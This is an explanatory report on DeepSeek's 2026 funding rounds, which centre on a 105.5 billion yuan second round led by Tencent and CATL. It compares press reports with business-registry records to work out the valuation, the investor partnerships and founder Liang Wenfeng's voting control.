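# DeepSeek's second funding round of 2026: the 105.5 billion yuan raise led by Tencent and CATL

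## DeepSeek and its first outside funding

In October and November 2026, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan, nearly $16 billion, in its second sale of shares to outside investors. The internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL contributed the most. It was the largest venture financing ever secured by a Chinese AI firm, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. Dollar figures here use the rate implied by that article's conversions, about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, unless a source gives its own dollar figure.

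Until June 2026, DeepSeek had no outside shareholders. Its first funding round, which closed that month, raised about 51 billion yuan but left almost all the votes with the founder, Liang Wenfeng. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the second round kept the same voting arrangement.

### Three years without investors

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. Liang had earlier founded High-Flyer, a quantitative hedge fund (one that trades using mathematical models), and DeepSeek began as its AI unit. The operating company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research (Hangzhou DeepSeek), dates from July 2023, according to *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026), a short notice on the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网.

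Accounts differ slightly on whose money kept DeepSeek running. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, traces all of it to High-Flyer's balance sheet, while the American technology news site The Information says it came from Liang's personal wealth. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, go further and call High-Flyer the owner. However, the business registry lists the shareholders before the first round as Liang and a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en. High-Flyer's profits may well have funded the company, but the fund did not hold the shares directly.

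DeepSeek became famous for V3, which it released in December 2024 with 53 pages of technical detail, and R1, a step-by-step reasoning model it released in January 2025. The newsletter writer crossingriver says in *DeepSeek's Reported US$7–10 Billion Funding Round* that R1 matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics, code and reasoning. DeepSeek reported that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of roughly $6 million for its base model, a fraction of what American competitors were spending. It released a preview of V4, its next-generation model, in April 2026.

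Throughout this period Liang kept to a rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization", according to TMTPost's *Seven Questions About DeepSeek's Over 50 Billion Yuan Financing Round* (2026). An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Venture investors profit by selling their shares at a higher price, so they have an interest in early revenue and an early listing, whereas Liang wanted to work towards artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human abilities across the board, and to publish the models openly. According to 陈's *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (2026), many people in the Chinese AI industry thought R1 was possible because DeepSeek had no outside investors. That is hard to test, since DeepSeek also had the backing of a rich hedge fund.

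The Information, citing three people familiar with Liang's thinking, attributed his change of course in April 2026 to the American developer Anthropic's release of a preview of Mythos, a model able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Liang concluded that matching such models would take far more data and computing power, according to the summary of that report in The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026). In late April, Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Raises Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* instead named more gradual pressures: rising training costs, stiffer competition, and the departure of key researchers to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and to the electronics maker Xiaomi.

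The size of the planned round suggests that both accounts are partly right. On 17 April The Information reported that DeepSeek was looking for at least $300 million at a valuation of more than $10 billion. By June the target had grown to about 50 billion yuan, some 25 times as much. Losing researchers to better-paying rivals could explain raising a few hundred million dollars, but not 50 billion yuan, which looks like a budget for computing.

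### Valuations, registered capital and partnerships

Suppose a company has a registered capital of 8 million yuan, all of it in the founder's name, and investors agree that the business is worth 800 million yuan before they put money in. This is the pre-money valuation. They then invest 200 million yuan in cash, which brings the post-money valuation to 1 billion yuan and gives them 20 percent of the company. When a newspaper reports a "valuation" without saying which kind it is, readers can't tell how large a stake the investors bought. If the 800 million yuan were the post-money valuation, the same investment would have bought 25 percent.

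Registered capital is the nominal capital that a Chinese company enters in the public registry to record each owner's share. The invented company gives the investors their 20 percent by raising its registered capital from 8 to 10 million yuan and entering the new 2 million in their name. The other 198 million yuan they paid goes into the company's reserves, which are not part of its registered capital. Anyone who looks the company up can therefore see the exact percentages but can't work out the price from them alone.

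Now suppose the investors instead pay their 200 million yuan into a limited partnership, which buys the 20 percent. The general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote the shares, while the limited partners supply the money and receive the returns. The general partner can be a small company that the founder owns and that contributes only a token amount. An investor who supplied 100 million yuan owns half the partnership and so indirectly owns 10 percent of the business. That investor gets 10 percent of the proceeds if the business is sold, but has no vote at the shareholders' meeting. The founder votes both his own 80 percent and the partnership's 20 percent.

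In July 2026, after DeepSeek's first funding round, the registered capital of Hangzhou DeepSeek rose from 15 million yuan to just under 16.45 million, the financial newspaper 证券时报 reported in *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). Outside investors had paid about 31 billion yuan, or more than 20,000 yuan for each yuan of registered capital added.

### Liang's 34 percent

In late April, before any investor signed, Liang raised the company's registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan and took up the whole increase himself. This raised his direct contribution from 100,000 yuan to 5.1 million and his direct stake from 1 percent to 34 percent. The stake held by Ningbo Cheng'en, a partnership, fell from 99 percent to 66 percent. Liang also owned much of that partnership, and Liu puts Liang's effective ownership after the change at 84.3 percent.

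Under Chinese company law, a 34 percent stake is enough to block special resolutions, such as changes to the charter or capital, mergers and dissolution, because they require a two-thirds majority. Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* reports that market observers saw the move as a standard precaution ahead of a funding round. With an effective 84 percent, Liang was in no danger of losing a vote in April, but the purchase gave him a veto in his own name that did not depend on any partnership agreement.

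### Who paid what in June

Within days of the report of a $10 billion valuation, *The Information* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were in talks to invest at more than $20 billion. In May, the *Financial Times* reported that the round might be led by the Big Fund, the state semiconductor fund formally called the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund. By early June, Reuters was reporting in the Hong Kong newspaper *The Standard* that DeepSeek was raising about 50 billion yuan from fewer than ten investors, at a post-money valuation of 350 to 400 billion yuan. *The Information* reported in mid-June that the round had closed, citing two people with direct knowledge. Liang was the largest backer, the Big Fund did not lead, and Alibaba was not among the investors named.

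The reported sums can be compared with registry records, which show that Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership formed in mid-May, became a shareholder of Hangzhou DeepSeek in July with about 8.52 percent. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (东方财富网, 2026) lists the partners in Hangzhou Chengli and their shares.

| Investor | Reported sum (billion yuan) | Share of Hangzhou Chengli |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | none listed |
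| Tencent | 10 | over 33% |
| CATL | 5 | about 11.7%, plus about 5% through the affiliated Puquan Capital |
| JD.com (online retail) | 3 | about 10% |
| NetEase (games) | 3 | about 10% |
| IDG Capital (venture capital) | 3 | about 10% |
| Monolith Capital | not reported | 9.7% |
| Shixiang | not reported | 5% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | not reported | 5% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 1 | outside the partnership; 0.28% of DeepSeek directly |

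The payments and the registry percentages in the two columns are consistent. If the partnership took in 30 billion yuan, Tencent's 10 billion is a third of it, CATL's 5 billion a sixth, and each 3 billion contribution a tenth, as in the registry. Adding the national fund's 1 billion and Liang's 20 billion gives the total of 51 billion yuan that Chinese media report. The match confirms the proportions but not the amounts, because halving every payment would leave the percentages unchanged. The evidence for the amounts comes from the unnamed sources and a stock exchange filing by the luggage maker Korrun. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) cites the filing for a post-money valuation above 350 billion yuan.

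The registry entries don't show what Liang's own 20 billion yuan paid for. The outside partners' shares of the partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, add up to roughly 100 percent. The partnership and the national fund together hold 8.8 percent of Hangzhou DeepSeek, which accounts for all the capital the company registered in July, so Liang's money bought no new shares then. It may have paid for the capital he took up in April, or he may have put it in without receiving shares. About two fifths of the "51 billion yuan round" is therefore known only from press reports, and outsiders put in closer to 31 billion yuan, or $4.6 billion.

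### The terms

Liang asked the investors to accept an arrangement that was unusual for a start-up. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* describes it, based on what sources told The Information.

Investors put their money into Hangzhou Chengli, a limited partnership managed by Liang, rather than directly into DeepSeek. Its general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, which also runs the second round's partnership, according to registry information in the technology site 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Liang owns 99 percent of Hangzhou Chengce, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026).

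Hangzhou Chengce decides how the partnership votes, so the investors have no votes in DeepSeek. Tencent's third of the partnership gives it an indirect stake of nearly 3 percent in the company and a claim to that share of any gains.

The investors also agreed not to sell their shares for five years, or until mid-2031, counting from the closing. Start-ups do not normally impose such a lock-up, and shares in ByteDance and OpenAI trade actively between private holders. People close to Liang told The Information that the clause was meant to keep out anyone hoping for a quick exit. Liang's team also insisted on checking the identity of every limited partner behind the participating funds, so that shares could not end up with unknown owners.

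In exchange, the investors received privileged financial information and priority in any later round. Both are ordinary venture capital terms, and an investor who cannot vote or sell has few other rights.

The National AI Industry Investment Fund was the one exception. It invested about 1 billion yuan directly in Hangzhou DeepSeek, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up. Its 0.28 percent stake is too small to sway any resolution, but the state investor appears on the shareholder list under its own name and can sell when it likes. Tencent got neither of these terms, though it invested ten times as much. The fund's main backer is the Big Fund, according to the Reuters report, which may be why the *Financial Times* had expected the Big Fund itself to invest.

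All this mattered more for Liang's control than the April purchase did. After the outside investors' capital was registered, his 5.1 million yuan made up 31 percent of the total, below the one-third threshold that had made 34 percent significant. He also votes the partnership's 8.5 percent through Hangzhou Chengce, which brings him back above the threshold, to 39.5 percent, excluding anything held through Ningbo Cheng'en.

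The public registry lists the partnership, its general partner and the national fund's direct stake. The Information reported the lock-up, the information rights and the identity checks, citing unnamed sources, and most of the Chinese and English articles that repeat these terms retell its report. TMTPost noted at the time that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had confirmed the report.

Experienced investors' acceptance of such terms suggests strong demand. The valuation had risen about fivefold in two months, and Liang could choose among those who wanted to invest. Instead of promising them profits, he told them at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek cared only about what made its models more intelligent, according to a source cited in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The investors' right to priority in later rounds soon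 became useful, because DeepSeek was in talks to raise more money within weeks of the closing.

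## How press reports followed the round from 50 to 105.5 billion yuan

On 14 July 2026, a month after the first round closed, The Information reported that DeepSeek wanted to raise another 50 billion yuan and was planning to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported a raise of at least 10 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of at least 480 billion. The reports don't really conflict, since Bloomberg gave only a minimum. According to DoNews' *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026), a column that retold the foreign coverage on 15 July, the final sum could be several times 10 billion.

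Over the next three and a half months, the reported total rose to 80 billion, then 100 billion and finally 105.5 billion yuan. DeepSeek confirmed none of these figures, which all come from journalists and their unnamed sources.

### A pause and a quiet restart

The talks stopped in late July. DeepSeek verbally told some prospective investors who had expected to sign within days that they would not be doing so, people familiar with the matter told Fan and Li of Bloomberg. These people attributed the suspension partly to Liang's frustration over posts that had gone viral that week about a supposed transcript of a meeting. In the transcript, Liang talked about relying on Nvidia's chips and about China's persistent lag behind the United States in AI. Bloomberg did not verify the transcript. Liang's reaction suggests that some of it was close to what he had said, although a garbled version might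 have annoyed him just as much.

The pause lasted less than two weeks. On 5 August, 邹 (2026) reported in the business magazine Caijing, in *DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, that the talks had resumed. The target was still 50 billion yuan, the pre-money valuation was now about 500 billion, and the parties planned to sign in late August. DeepSeek and the investors in the talks wanted to keep a low profile this time. Some firms that had been keen in July told the magazine that nobody had informed them of the restart and, as far as they knew, the deal was still on hold.

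On 25 August The Information reported that the second round was going ahead at full speed. The round did not close in August as planned, and the next reports of its size came six weeks later.

### October: from 80 billion to 105.5 billion

Bloomberg reported on 6 October that DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan, with Tencent and CATL among the largest investors. The final amount could approach 100 billion based on signed term sheets, according to TechNode's summary, *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). A term sheet sets out the amount and price an investor has agreed to in principle, before lawyers draw up a binding contract, so Bloomberg warned that details might still change.

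Reuters credited Bloomberg with the news in a report the same day, and its own source, a person with knowledge of the matter, also put the total above 80 billion yuan. That person and a second source expected the round to close in October, according to the Reuters text in The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek set to net over $12b in new fundraising, source says* (2026).

On 22 October four news organisations reported a total of about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion. Bloomberg was again early, and Reuters then reported that DeepSeek was finalising the round and expected to close it within days, though the financial terms could still change, according to China Daily's *DeepSeek nears $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026). A source told the Chinese newspaper Shanghai Securities News that the target had risen from 50 billion to around 100 billion yuan, according to Global Times'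 *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026).

Unlike the other three, The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had already completed the round, at nearly double its initial target. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) summarises the Journal's article. The disagreement may be mostly about the meaning of "complete". People in the trade may call a round complete when the investors sign, when they pay, or when the authorities register the new shares, and the registry entry for this round did not change until November.

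The most detailed account, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, came on 30 October and drew on details of the round that the publication had obtained. A Chinese summary on DoNews gives the total as 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, with sums for many of them. The earlier sources had all given round numbers, as people describing a deal from memory usually do. A figure as exact as 105.5 billion, with a breakdown by investor, more likely comes from a document.

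### Whose word the figures rest on

The table lists the reports for which journalists had sources of their own.

| Date | News organisation | Total (billion yuan) | Stated source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | The Information | 50 (target) | three people with knowledge of the matter |
| 5 August | Caijing | 50 (target) | several people involved in the deal |
| 6 October | Bloomberg | at least 80, perhaps near 100 | people familiar with the matter |
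| 6 October | Reuters | more than 80 | one person, plus a second on the timing |
| 22 October | Bloomberg | 100 | people familiar with the talks |
| 22 October | Reuters | about 100 | two people familiar with the matter |
| 22 October | Shanghai Securities News | about 100 | one person familiar with the matter |
| 22 October | The Wall Street Journal | about 100 ($15 billion) | people familiar with the matter |
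| 30 October | The Information | 105.5 | details of the round it had obtained |

Most other articles about the round repeat one or more of these. For example, China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) rewrites an article in The Next Web, which had itself rewritten Bloomberg's. Such copies add no evidence and can make the existing evidence less clear. Gonzalez (2026), in *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, treated the money as already raised on a day when Reuters still expected the round to close days later.

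Republished reports can also be out of date. When Bloomberg published its report on 22 October, Reuters at first said it could not immediately verify the report. EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Reports DeepSeek Round at 100 Billion Yuan, About Twice June Raise* (2026) still repeated that caution at 11:09 UTC, more than four hours after China Daily had published an article citing Reuters' two sources. A reader who found only the EconoTimes article would have thought the figure less certain than it was.

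The total of about 100 billion yuan is therefore well supported, because four newsrooms reported it on the same day and The Information reported a similar figure a week later. The exact figure of 105.5 billion is less certain because in October it came only from The Information. The Chinese and English articles that gave the same figure were repeating its report.

Reuters cited two unnamed people and Bloomberg did not name its sources either, so the same banker or investor could have spoken to both. The confirmation from Reuters' sources adds some support for the number, but it may not be independent evidence.

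The people who know the terms of a private deal are mostly investors, their advisers and the company's staff, and they stand to gain or lose by what the press prints. News that a round is oversubscribed may hurry a hesitant investor. It also helps existing shareholders who hope for a high price when the company lists. An investor left out of the deal might have the opposite motive. Liang's anger in July suggests that the leaks then came from the investors' side rather than from him. The leaks continued after the restart. On 24 September The Information published a revenue figure that Liang had given at another investor meeting, as China Daily notes.

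DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment in July, and it had not replied to Caijing by the time the magazine published in August. Bloomberg tried again during the October public holiday and got no answer. Reuters wrote to DeepSeek, Tencent and CATL on 6 October and had not heard from any of them when it published. DeepSeek declined to comment to Global Times on 22 October. Its silence is little evidence for or against the reports, because a private company has no general duty to correct press reports about its fundraising.

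Later events are a better check on these reports. Bloomberg's estimate of 6 October, that the round might approach 100 billion yuan, was within about 5 percent of the figure The Information published three and a half weeks later. In November the business registry showed 31 new investing entities, where The Information had counted nearly 30 investors, a small difference that would arise if some investors used more than one entity. The reports were less accurate on dates. Caijing's sources expected signatures in late August, but the round closed about two months after that. Negotiations can be delayed, so the sources may have described the plan accurately at the time. Still, this record is a reason to trust the reports more on the amounts investors had committed than on timing.

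### Why the round doubled

Bloomberg reported on 6 October that investor interest had pushed commitments above the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek first sought. China Money Network dates the surge to the introduction of DeepSeek's latest model, which was then V4.1-Flash, released in September. Reuters' source also described massive interest from existing and new investors, and The Wall Street Journal reported strong demand.

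A new model can change investors' minds. 邹 cites Moonshot, a rival Chinese developer that opened a funding round in June. Middlemen spent days trying to place its shares without finding a buyer. After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model to worldwide attention, the same shares became scarce, and some sellers of existing stock raised their prices on the spot.

Long before September, DeepSeek had more willing investors than it could take. One investor involved in the deal told Caijing that the first round had attracted more than 100 billion yuan of interest. DeepSeek raised about 50 billion, so the magazine estimated that investors still wanted to put in at least another 50 billion. The unmet demand may have been nearer 70 billion, because about 20 billion of the money raised was Liang's own. These expressions of interest weren't binding, and investors tend to ask for too much when they expect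 to get less than they ask for. But even half of 70 billion would have filled most of the second round's original target before anyone had seen V4.1-Flash. Some first-round investors were also considering putting in more. The new model may have added to this existing demand.

Investor demand made it possible for DeepSeek to raise twice as much, but it doesn't explain why Liang wanted to. He had left many would-be investors out in June and could have done so again. He could also have raised the price, but it hardly changed. TMTPost puts the valuation after the round at 615.5 billion yuan, which implies a pre-money valuation of 510 billion, close to the 500 billion that Caijing reported in August. To raise 105.5 billion yuan at that price, Liang and the earlier investors gave up about 17 percent of DeepSeek's future value, compared with about 9 percent if they had raised 50 billion, though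 Liang kept almost all the votes.

The Information reported on 30 October that DeepSeek wanted the money because the price of Nvidia's high-end chips kept rising in China and because it wanted a reserve in case the AI boom collapsed. Both reasons reached Chinese readers through summaries such as those on DoNews and TMTPost. TMTPost reported that the price of a server with eight of the chips had risen by a little over a quarter, and it connected the fear of a collapse with the falling shares of MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese AI developers that had already gone public.

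Chip prices can explain only part of the increase. Even if DeepSeek had meant to spend all of the original 50 billion yuan on such servers, which it was never going to do, a rise of that size would have increased the cost to about 63 billion. That leaves more than 40 billion yuan of the final total unexplained. The rest may be the reserve. Liang's plans may also have grown between July and October, which none of the reports rules out.

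It is also unclear whether Liang ever formally set a new target. On 6 October, Bloomberg and Reuters both described the 80 billion yuan as commitments exceeding a 50 billion target. By 22 October, Bloomberg was treating 80 billion as a target itself, one of at least two increases on the way to 100 billion. The Information reported that DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partway through. Liang may have decided on each increase in advance, or he may have kept accepting offers and revised the number afterwards, in which case demand did more than any budget to set the final size.

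The reserve is the hardest reason to check, because it concerns what Liang expected rather than anything he bought. But someone promoting the deal would have had little reason to invent it, since investors are unlikely to want to hear that a founder is selling them more shares partly because he fears money for AI companies may soon run short.

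## What the business registry shows

Before 19 November, every figure for the second round came from unnamed sources. On that day, Chinese news outlets reported the first official record of the deal. Hangzhou DeepSeek had increased its registered capital by about 21 percent, from 16,447,496 to 19,918,707 yuan. It also had a new shareholder, the limited partnership Hangzhou Chengyan, which held 17.265 percent. Hangzhou Chengyan had taken in 31 new partners, including a Tencent subsidiary and three funds linked to CATL.

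The registry record does not give the amount DeepSeek raised or its valuation, and DeepSeek has not published either figure. But the record does give exact ownership shares, so one reliable figure for what an investor paid is enough to calculate both. This calculation supports the reported total of 105.5 billion yuan but casts doubt on the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan.

### How a registry change reaches the press

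Chinese companies have to register their capital and shareholders with the local market regulator. The government publishes the entries on a free website, the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. Most articles about DeepSeek's registration instead cite Qichacha or Tianyancha, two commercial services that copy the official records into searchable apps. The apps also link the records, so a user who looks up Hangzhou DeepSeek can open a shareholder's entry, see that shareholder's partners, and continue to the companies behind them.

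The services also write short notices about changes, which news sites reprint. Tianyancha wrote *DeepSeek增资至约1992万*, for example, and DoNews reprinted it with a note saying that DoNews does not vouch for its accuracy.

At least seven Chinese outlets ran the story between 14:13 and 18:30 on 19 November, but they all relied on the same registry record and so count as one source. The next day IT之家 checked the official system directly and found the same registered capital. Qichacha and Tianyancha also both list 17.265 percent for Hangzhou Chengyan, so a copying error is unlikely.

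The articles give no date for the change beyond "recently", so the regulator may have recorded it before the press reported it on 19 November. Some news reports had described the second round as complete on 22 October, four weeks before the news of the registry change. That delay is in line with the first round, which closed on 16 June and led to a change of registered capital on 14 July.

On the day the first round closed, DoNews' *DeepSeek公司近期增资至1500万* (2026) carried a Tianyancha notice that reported the 50 billion yuan financing and then a recent increase in registered capital to 15 million yuan. The increase dated from April, and Liang had taken up all of it himself. The notice was accurate, but because it mentioned the financing first, readers could easily have taken the increase for the investors' shares.

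### A partnership with a nominal 3.44 billion yuan

Hangzhou Chengyan was established in August 2026, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (2026). This fits press accounts that the funding talks resumed that month and that the parties hoped to sign then.

The partnership started with registered contributions of 6,000 yuan. Hangzhou Chengce, the company Liang controls, held 5,000 yuan, or 83.33 percent, and Liang held the other 1,000 yuan. When the investors joined, Liang left the list of partners and Hangzhou Chengce's share fell to 0.0001 percent, 智东西 reported. A Chinese limited partnership needs at least two partners, so Liang was probably included only to meet that minimum until then. Hangzhou Chengce may have kept its full contribution, because 5,000 yuan is about 0.0001 percent of the new total.

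Hangzhou Chengyan's registered contributions now total 3,438,979,000 yuan, which is a nominal figure and not the amount raised. The partnership's holding in Hangzhou DeepSeek has a registered value of 3,438,974 yuan. Multiplying that value by 1,000 and adding Hangzhou Chengce's 5,000 yuan gives the total. Whoever drew up the papers apparently assigned the investors 1,000 yuan in the partnership for every yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, regardless of how much they were paying.

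One of the partners is a fund that the investment firm Monolith Capital set up for the deal. The games company Perfect World, which invested in it, announced on 22 October that the fund had raised 7.52 billion yuan, according to 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). The fund's 7.174 percent stake in Hangzhou Chengyan corresponds to only 247 million yuan of registered contributions. If the fund had paid only that amount, Monolith would have raised about 30 times what it needed.

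### Working out the price

Tencent paid 10 billion yuan, according to a report by The Information that 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026) summarises. The calculation below, which is this report's own, combines that figure with Tencent's 9.5653 percent share of Hangzhou Chengyan and assumes that all investors in the round paid the same price.

| What is calculated | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money paid into Hangzhou Chengyan | 10 billion ÷ 9.5653% | 104.5 billion yuan |
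| Price of one yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital | 104.5 billion ÷ 3,438,974 | about 30,400 yuan |
| Sum raised in the round | 30,400 × 3,471,211 (all new capital) | 105.5 billion yuan |
| Pre-money valuation | 30,400 × 16,447,496 (old capital) | 500 billion yuan |
| Post-money valuation | 30,400 × 19,918,707 (total capital) | 605.5 billion yuan |

Two of these results match figures that journalists had already published. The Information reported on 30 October that the round had raised 105.5 billion yuan. People involved in the deal gave 邹 the pre-money valuation of 500 billion in August, and 动察Beating wrote on 22 October that it had not changed as the round grew.

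The other partners' percentages support the assumption that all partners paid the same price. At Tencent's rate, 1 billion yuan buys 0.95653 percent of the partnership, and the stakes of 26 of the 31 partners convert to whole multiples of 100 million yuan. The social media company Xiaohongshu, for example, has 0.9565 percent, or 1 billion yuan, and the online travel company Ctrip has 1.4348 percent, or 1.5 billion. Three of the five exceptions are the CATL funds, which total exactly 10 billion. Investors usually commit round sums, and so many of these amounts would not be round if some partners had paid more per share than others.

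The Information had also published sums for particular investors, which 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) relays. Monolith put in 7.5 billion yuan and Boyu Capital 3.5 billion, exactly what their registry percentages imply. IDG Capital invested 6.5 billion over the two rounds, reportedly including 3 billion in June. That leaves 3.5 billion for the second round, close to the 3.47 billion implied by the registry. These sums appeared almost three weeks before the press reported the registry change, so probably nobody derived them from the percentages.

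As in the first round, matching proportions don't prove the amounts. But if every investor had paid half the reported sum, the pre-money valuation would have been 250 billion yuan, below the valuation investors paid in June, and Monolith's fund would have held 7.52 billion yuan for a payment of 3.75 billion. The fund's size is the better evidence because it comes from a listed company's announcement rather than an unnamed source.

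证券时报 put the round at 100 to 105.5 billion yuan, citing people with knowledge of the deal. The calculation also suggests that the higher figure is more likely, because at 100 billion the registry shares would imply a pre-money valuation of 474 billion yuan, which no source has reported. The lower figure is probably the rounded total that other newspapers gave in October.

The financial news outlet 第一财经 used a similar method in July, after the first round. It divided a Monolith fund's investment of 2.9 billion yuan by the fund's indirect stake of 0.8265 percent and got a valuation of about 351 billion yuan for DeepSeek. The same calculation for the supplement maker By-Health, which had paid 130 million yuan for 0.04 percent, gave 325 billion. Most of the difference may come from rounding. A stake reported as 0.04 percent could be between 0.035 and 0.045 percent, which would put the valuation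 between 289 and 371 billion yuan.

Tencent's percentage stake in Hangzhou Chengyan is given to four decimal places, so rounding hardly affects it. The 10 billion yuan figure for Tencent's investment is less precise. If Tencent actually paid 9.95 or 10.05 billion, all the results would shift by half a percent, and the post-money valuation would be between about 602.5 and 608.6 billion yuan, still below 615.5 billion.

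### 605.5 or 615.5 billion yuan

The higher valuation appeared on 30 October in Chinese articles based on foreign reporting, including those by 金融界 and TMTPost. 智东西's detailed summary of The Information's article gives the 105.5 billion yuan but no valuation. 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) reports that by 19 November 证券时报 was citing people with knowledge of the deal for a post-money valuation of about 615.5 billion yuan, and adds that the company had not confirmed it. Yicai Global printed the valuation directly after the new registered capital, so a reader might well conclude that both figures came from the registry.

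The 615.5 billion yuan valuation doesn't fit the registered shares, whatever Tencent paid. The new capital makes up 17.43 percent of the total, so if investors paid 105.5 billion yuan for it, DeepSeek is worth about 605.5 billion. For a valuation of 615.5 billion, they would have had to pay about 107.3 billion.

The published figure of 615.5 billion yuan may be a simple slip. It ends in the same decimal as the 105.5 billion raised, which suggests that somebody added the raise to a round pre-money valuation. Starting from 500 billion gives 605.5 billion, one digit away from the published figure. If there was no slip, the starting valuation was 510 billion.

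Employee stock options could account for a pre-money valuation of 510 billion yuan. Companies often include shares promised to staff in a valuation, even before those shares are registered. DeepSeek did this in June, according to 动察Beating. Its agreed pre-money valuation was about 350 billion yuan, and a new option pool of 5 percent, worth about 17.5 billion, raised the figure to 367.5 billion. The same pool would have been worth about 25 billion yuan at the second round's price, but the gap is only 10 billion. A new, smaller pool would fit, but none of the reports mentions one.

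On 24 November the Hong Kong newspaper 信報 published another post-money valuation, 607.8 billion yuan, in *AI丨DeepSeek最新估值或達6078億元人民幣* (2026). It cited market sources and gave the same 105.5 billion yuan for the round. This valuation is much closer to the registry-based result, and small costs could explain the remaining difference. For instance, treating the whole 7.52 billion yuan in Monolith's fund as payment for DeepSeek shares gives a valuation of 607.1 billion yuan, but part of that money probably went on fees.

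The source of the extra 10 billion yuan therefore remains unknown. 605.5 billion yuan is the better figure for the value of the shares now on the register. The two valuations differ by less than 2 percent, which is small compared with the uncertainty about what DeepSeek is worth.

### The new shares outside the partnership

Registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, of which Hangzhou Chengyan took up 3,438,974 yuan. Someone else acquired the remaining 32,237 yuan, which would have cost about 980 million yuan at the round's price. Press reports name Hangzhou Chengyan as the only new shareholder, so the other buyer must have been an existing one. The candidates are Liang, the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en, the first round's partnership Hangzhou Chengli, and the National AI Industry Investment Fund.

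The state fund is by far the most likely. The Information reported that it invested 1 billion yuan in the second round, the same amount as in the first, according to 智东西. 红星资本局 puts the first-round amount more precisely at about 980 million yuan and lists the fund among the state investors in the second round. The fund is not one of the 31 new partners in Hangzhou Chengyan, so if it took part, it must have bought its shares some other way. In June it had bought them directly.

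The number of investors also fits. Three of the 31 partners belong to CATL and two to the investment bank CICC, so there are 28 separate investors, or 29 with the state fund. The Information counted nearly 30. The fund's current entry on the shareholder list would settle whether it bought the missing shares. It held about 0.28 percent before the round and should now hold about 0.39 percent if it did.

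A direct holding would also give the fund votes on its new shares, as it has on its old ones.

### Who votes the shares

The next table shows how the second round changed the ownership of Hangzhou DeepSeek. The percentages after the round are calculated from the registered amounts and assume that the state fund bought the shares outside the partnership. If one of the other shareholders bought them, its stake would be less than 0.2 percentage points higher.

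| Shareholder | Before the round | After the round | Who decides its vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, directly | 31.0% | 25.6% | Liang |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 60.2% | 49.7% | probably Liang, who owns much of it |
| Hangzhou Chengli (first-round investors) | 8.5% | 7.0% | Hangzhou Chengce |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (second-round investors) | none | 17.3% | Hangzhou Chengce |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.28% | about 0.4% | the fund |

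Outside investors have bought almost a quarter of DeepSeek over the two rounds, but they hold nearly all of their shares through partnerships that Liang's company runs. Tencent, for example, has an indirect stake of about 1.65 percent from the second round (9.5653 percent of 17.265 percent) and roughly 4 percent in all. 郑 reported that second-round investors have no votes.

Selling shares this way reduced Liang's direct stake by more than five percentage points without weakening his voting power, because Hangzhou Chengce gained the votes on Hangzhou Chengyan's 17.3 percent. His direct stake and the two investor partnerships together now carry 49.9 percent of the votes, up from 39.5 percent after the first round. That is just short of a majority, so Ningbo Cheng'en's vote still matters. If Liang also decides its vote, he controls about 99.6 percent, all but the state fund's shares.

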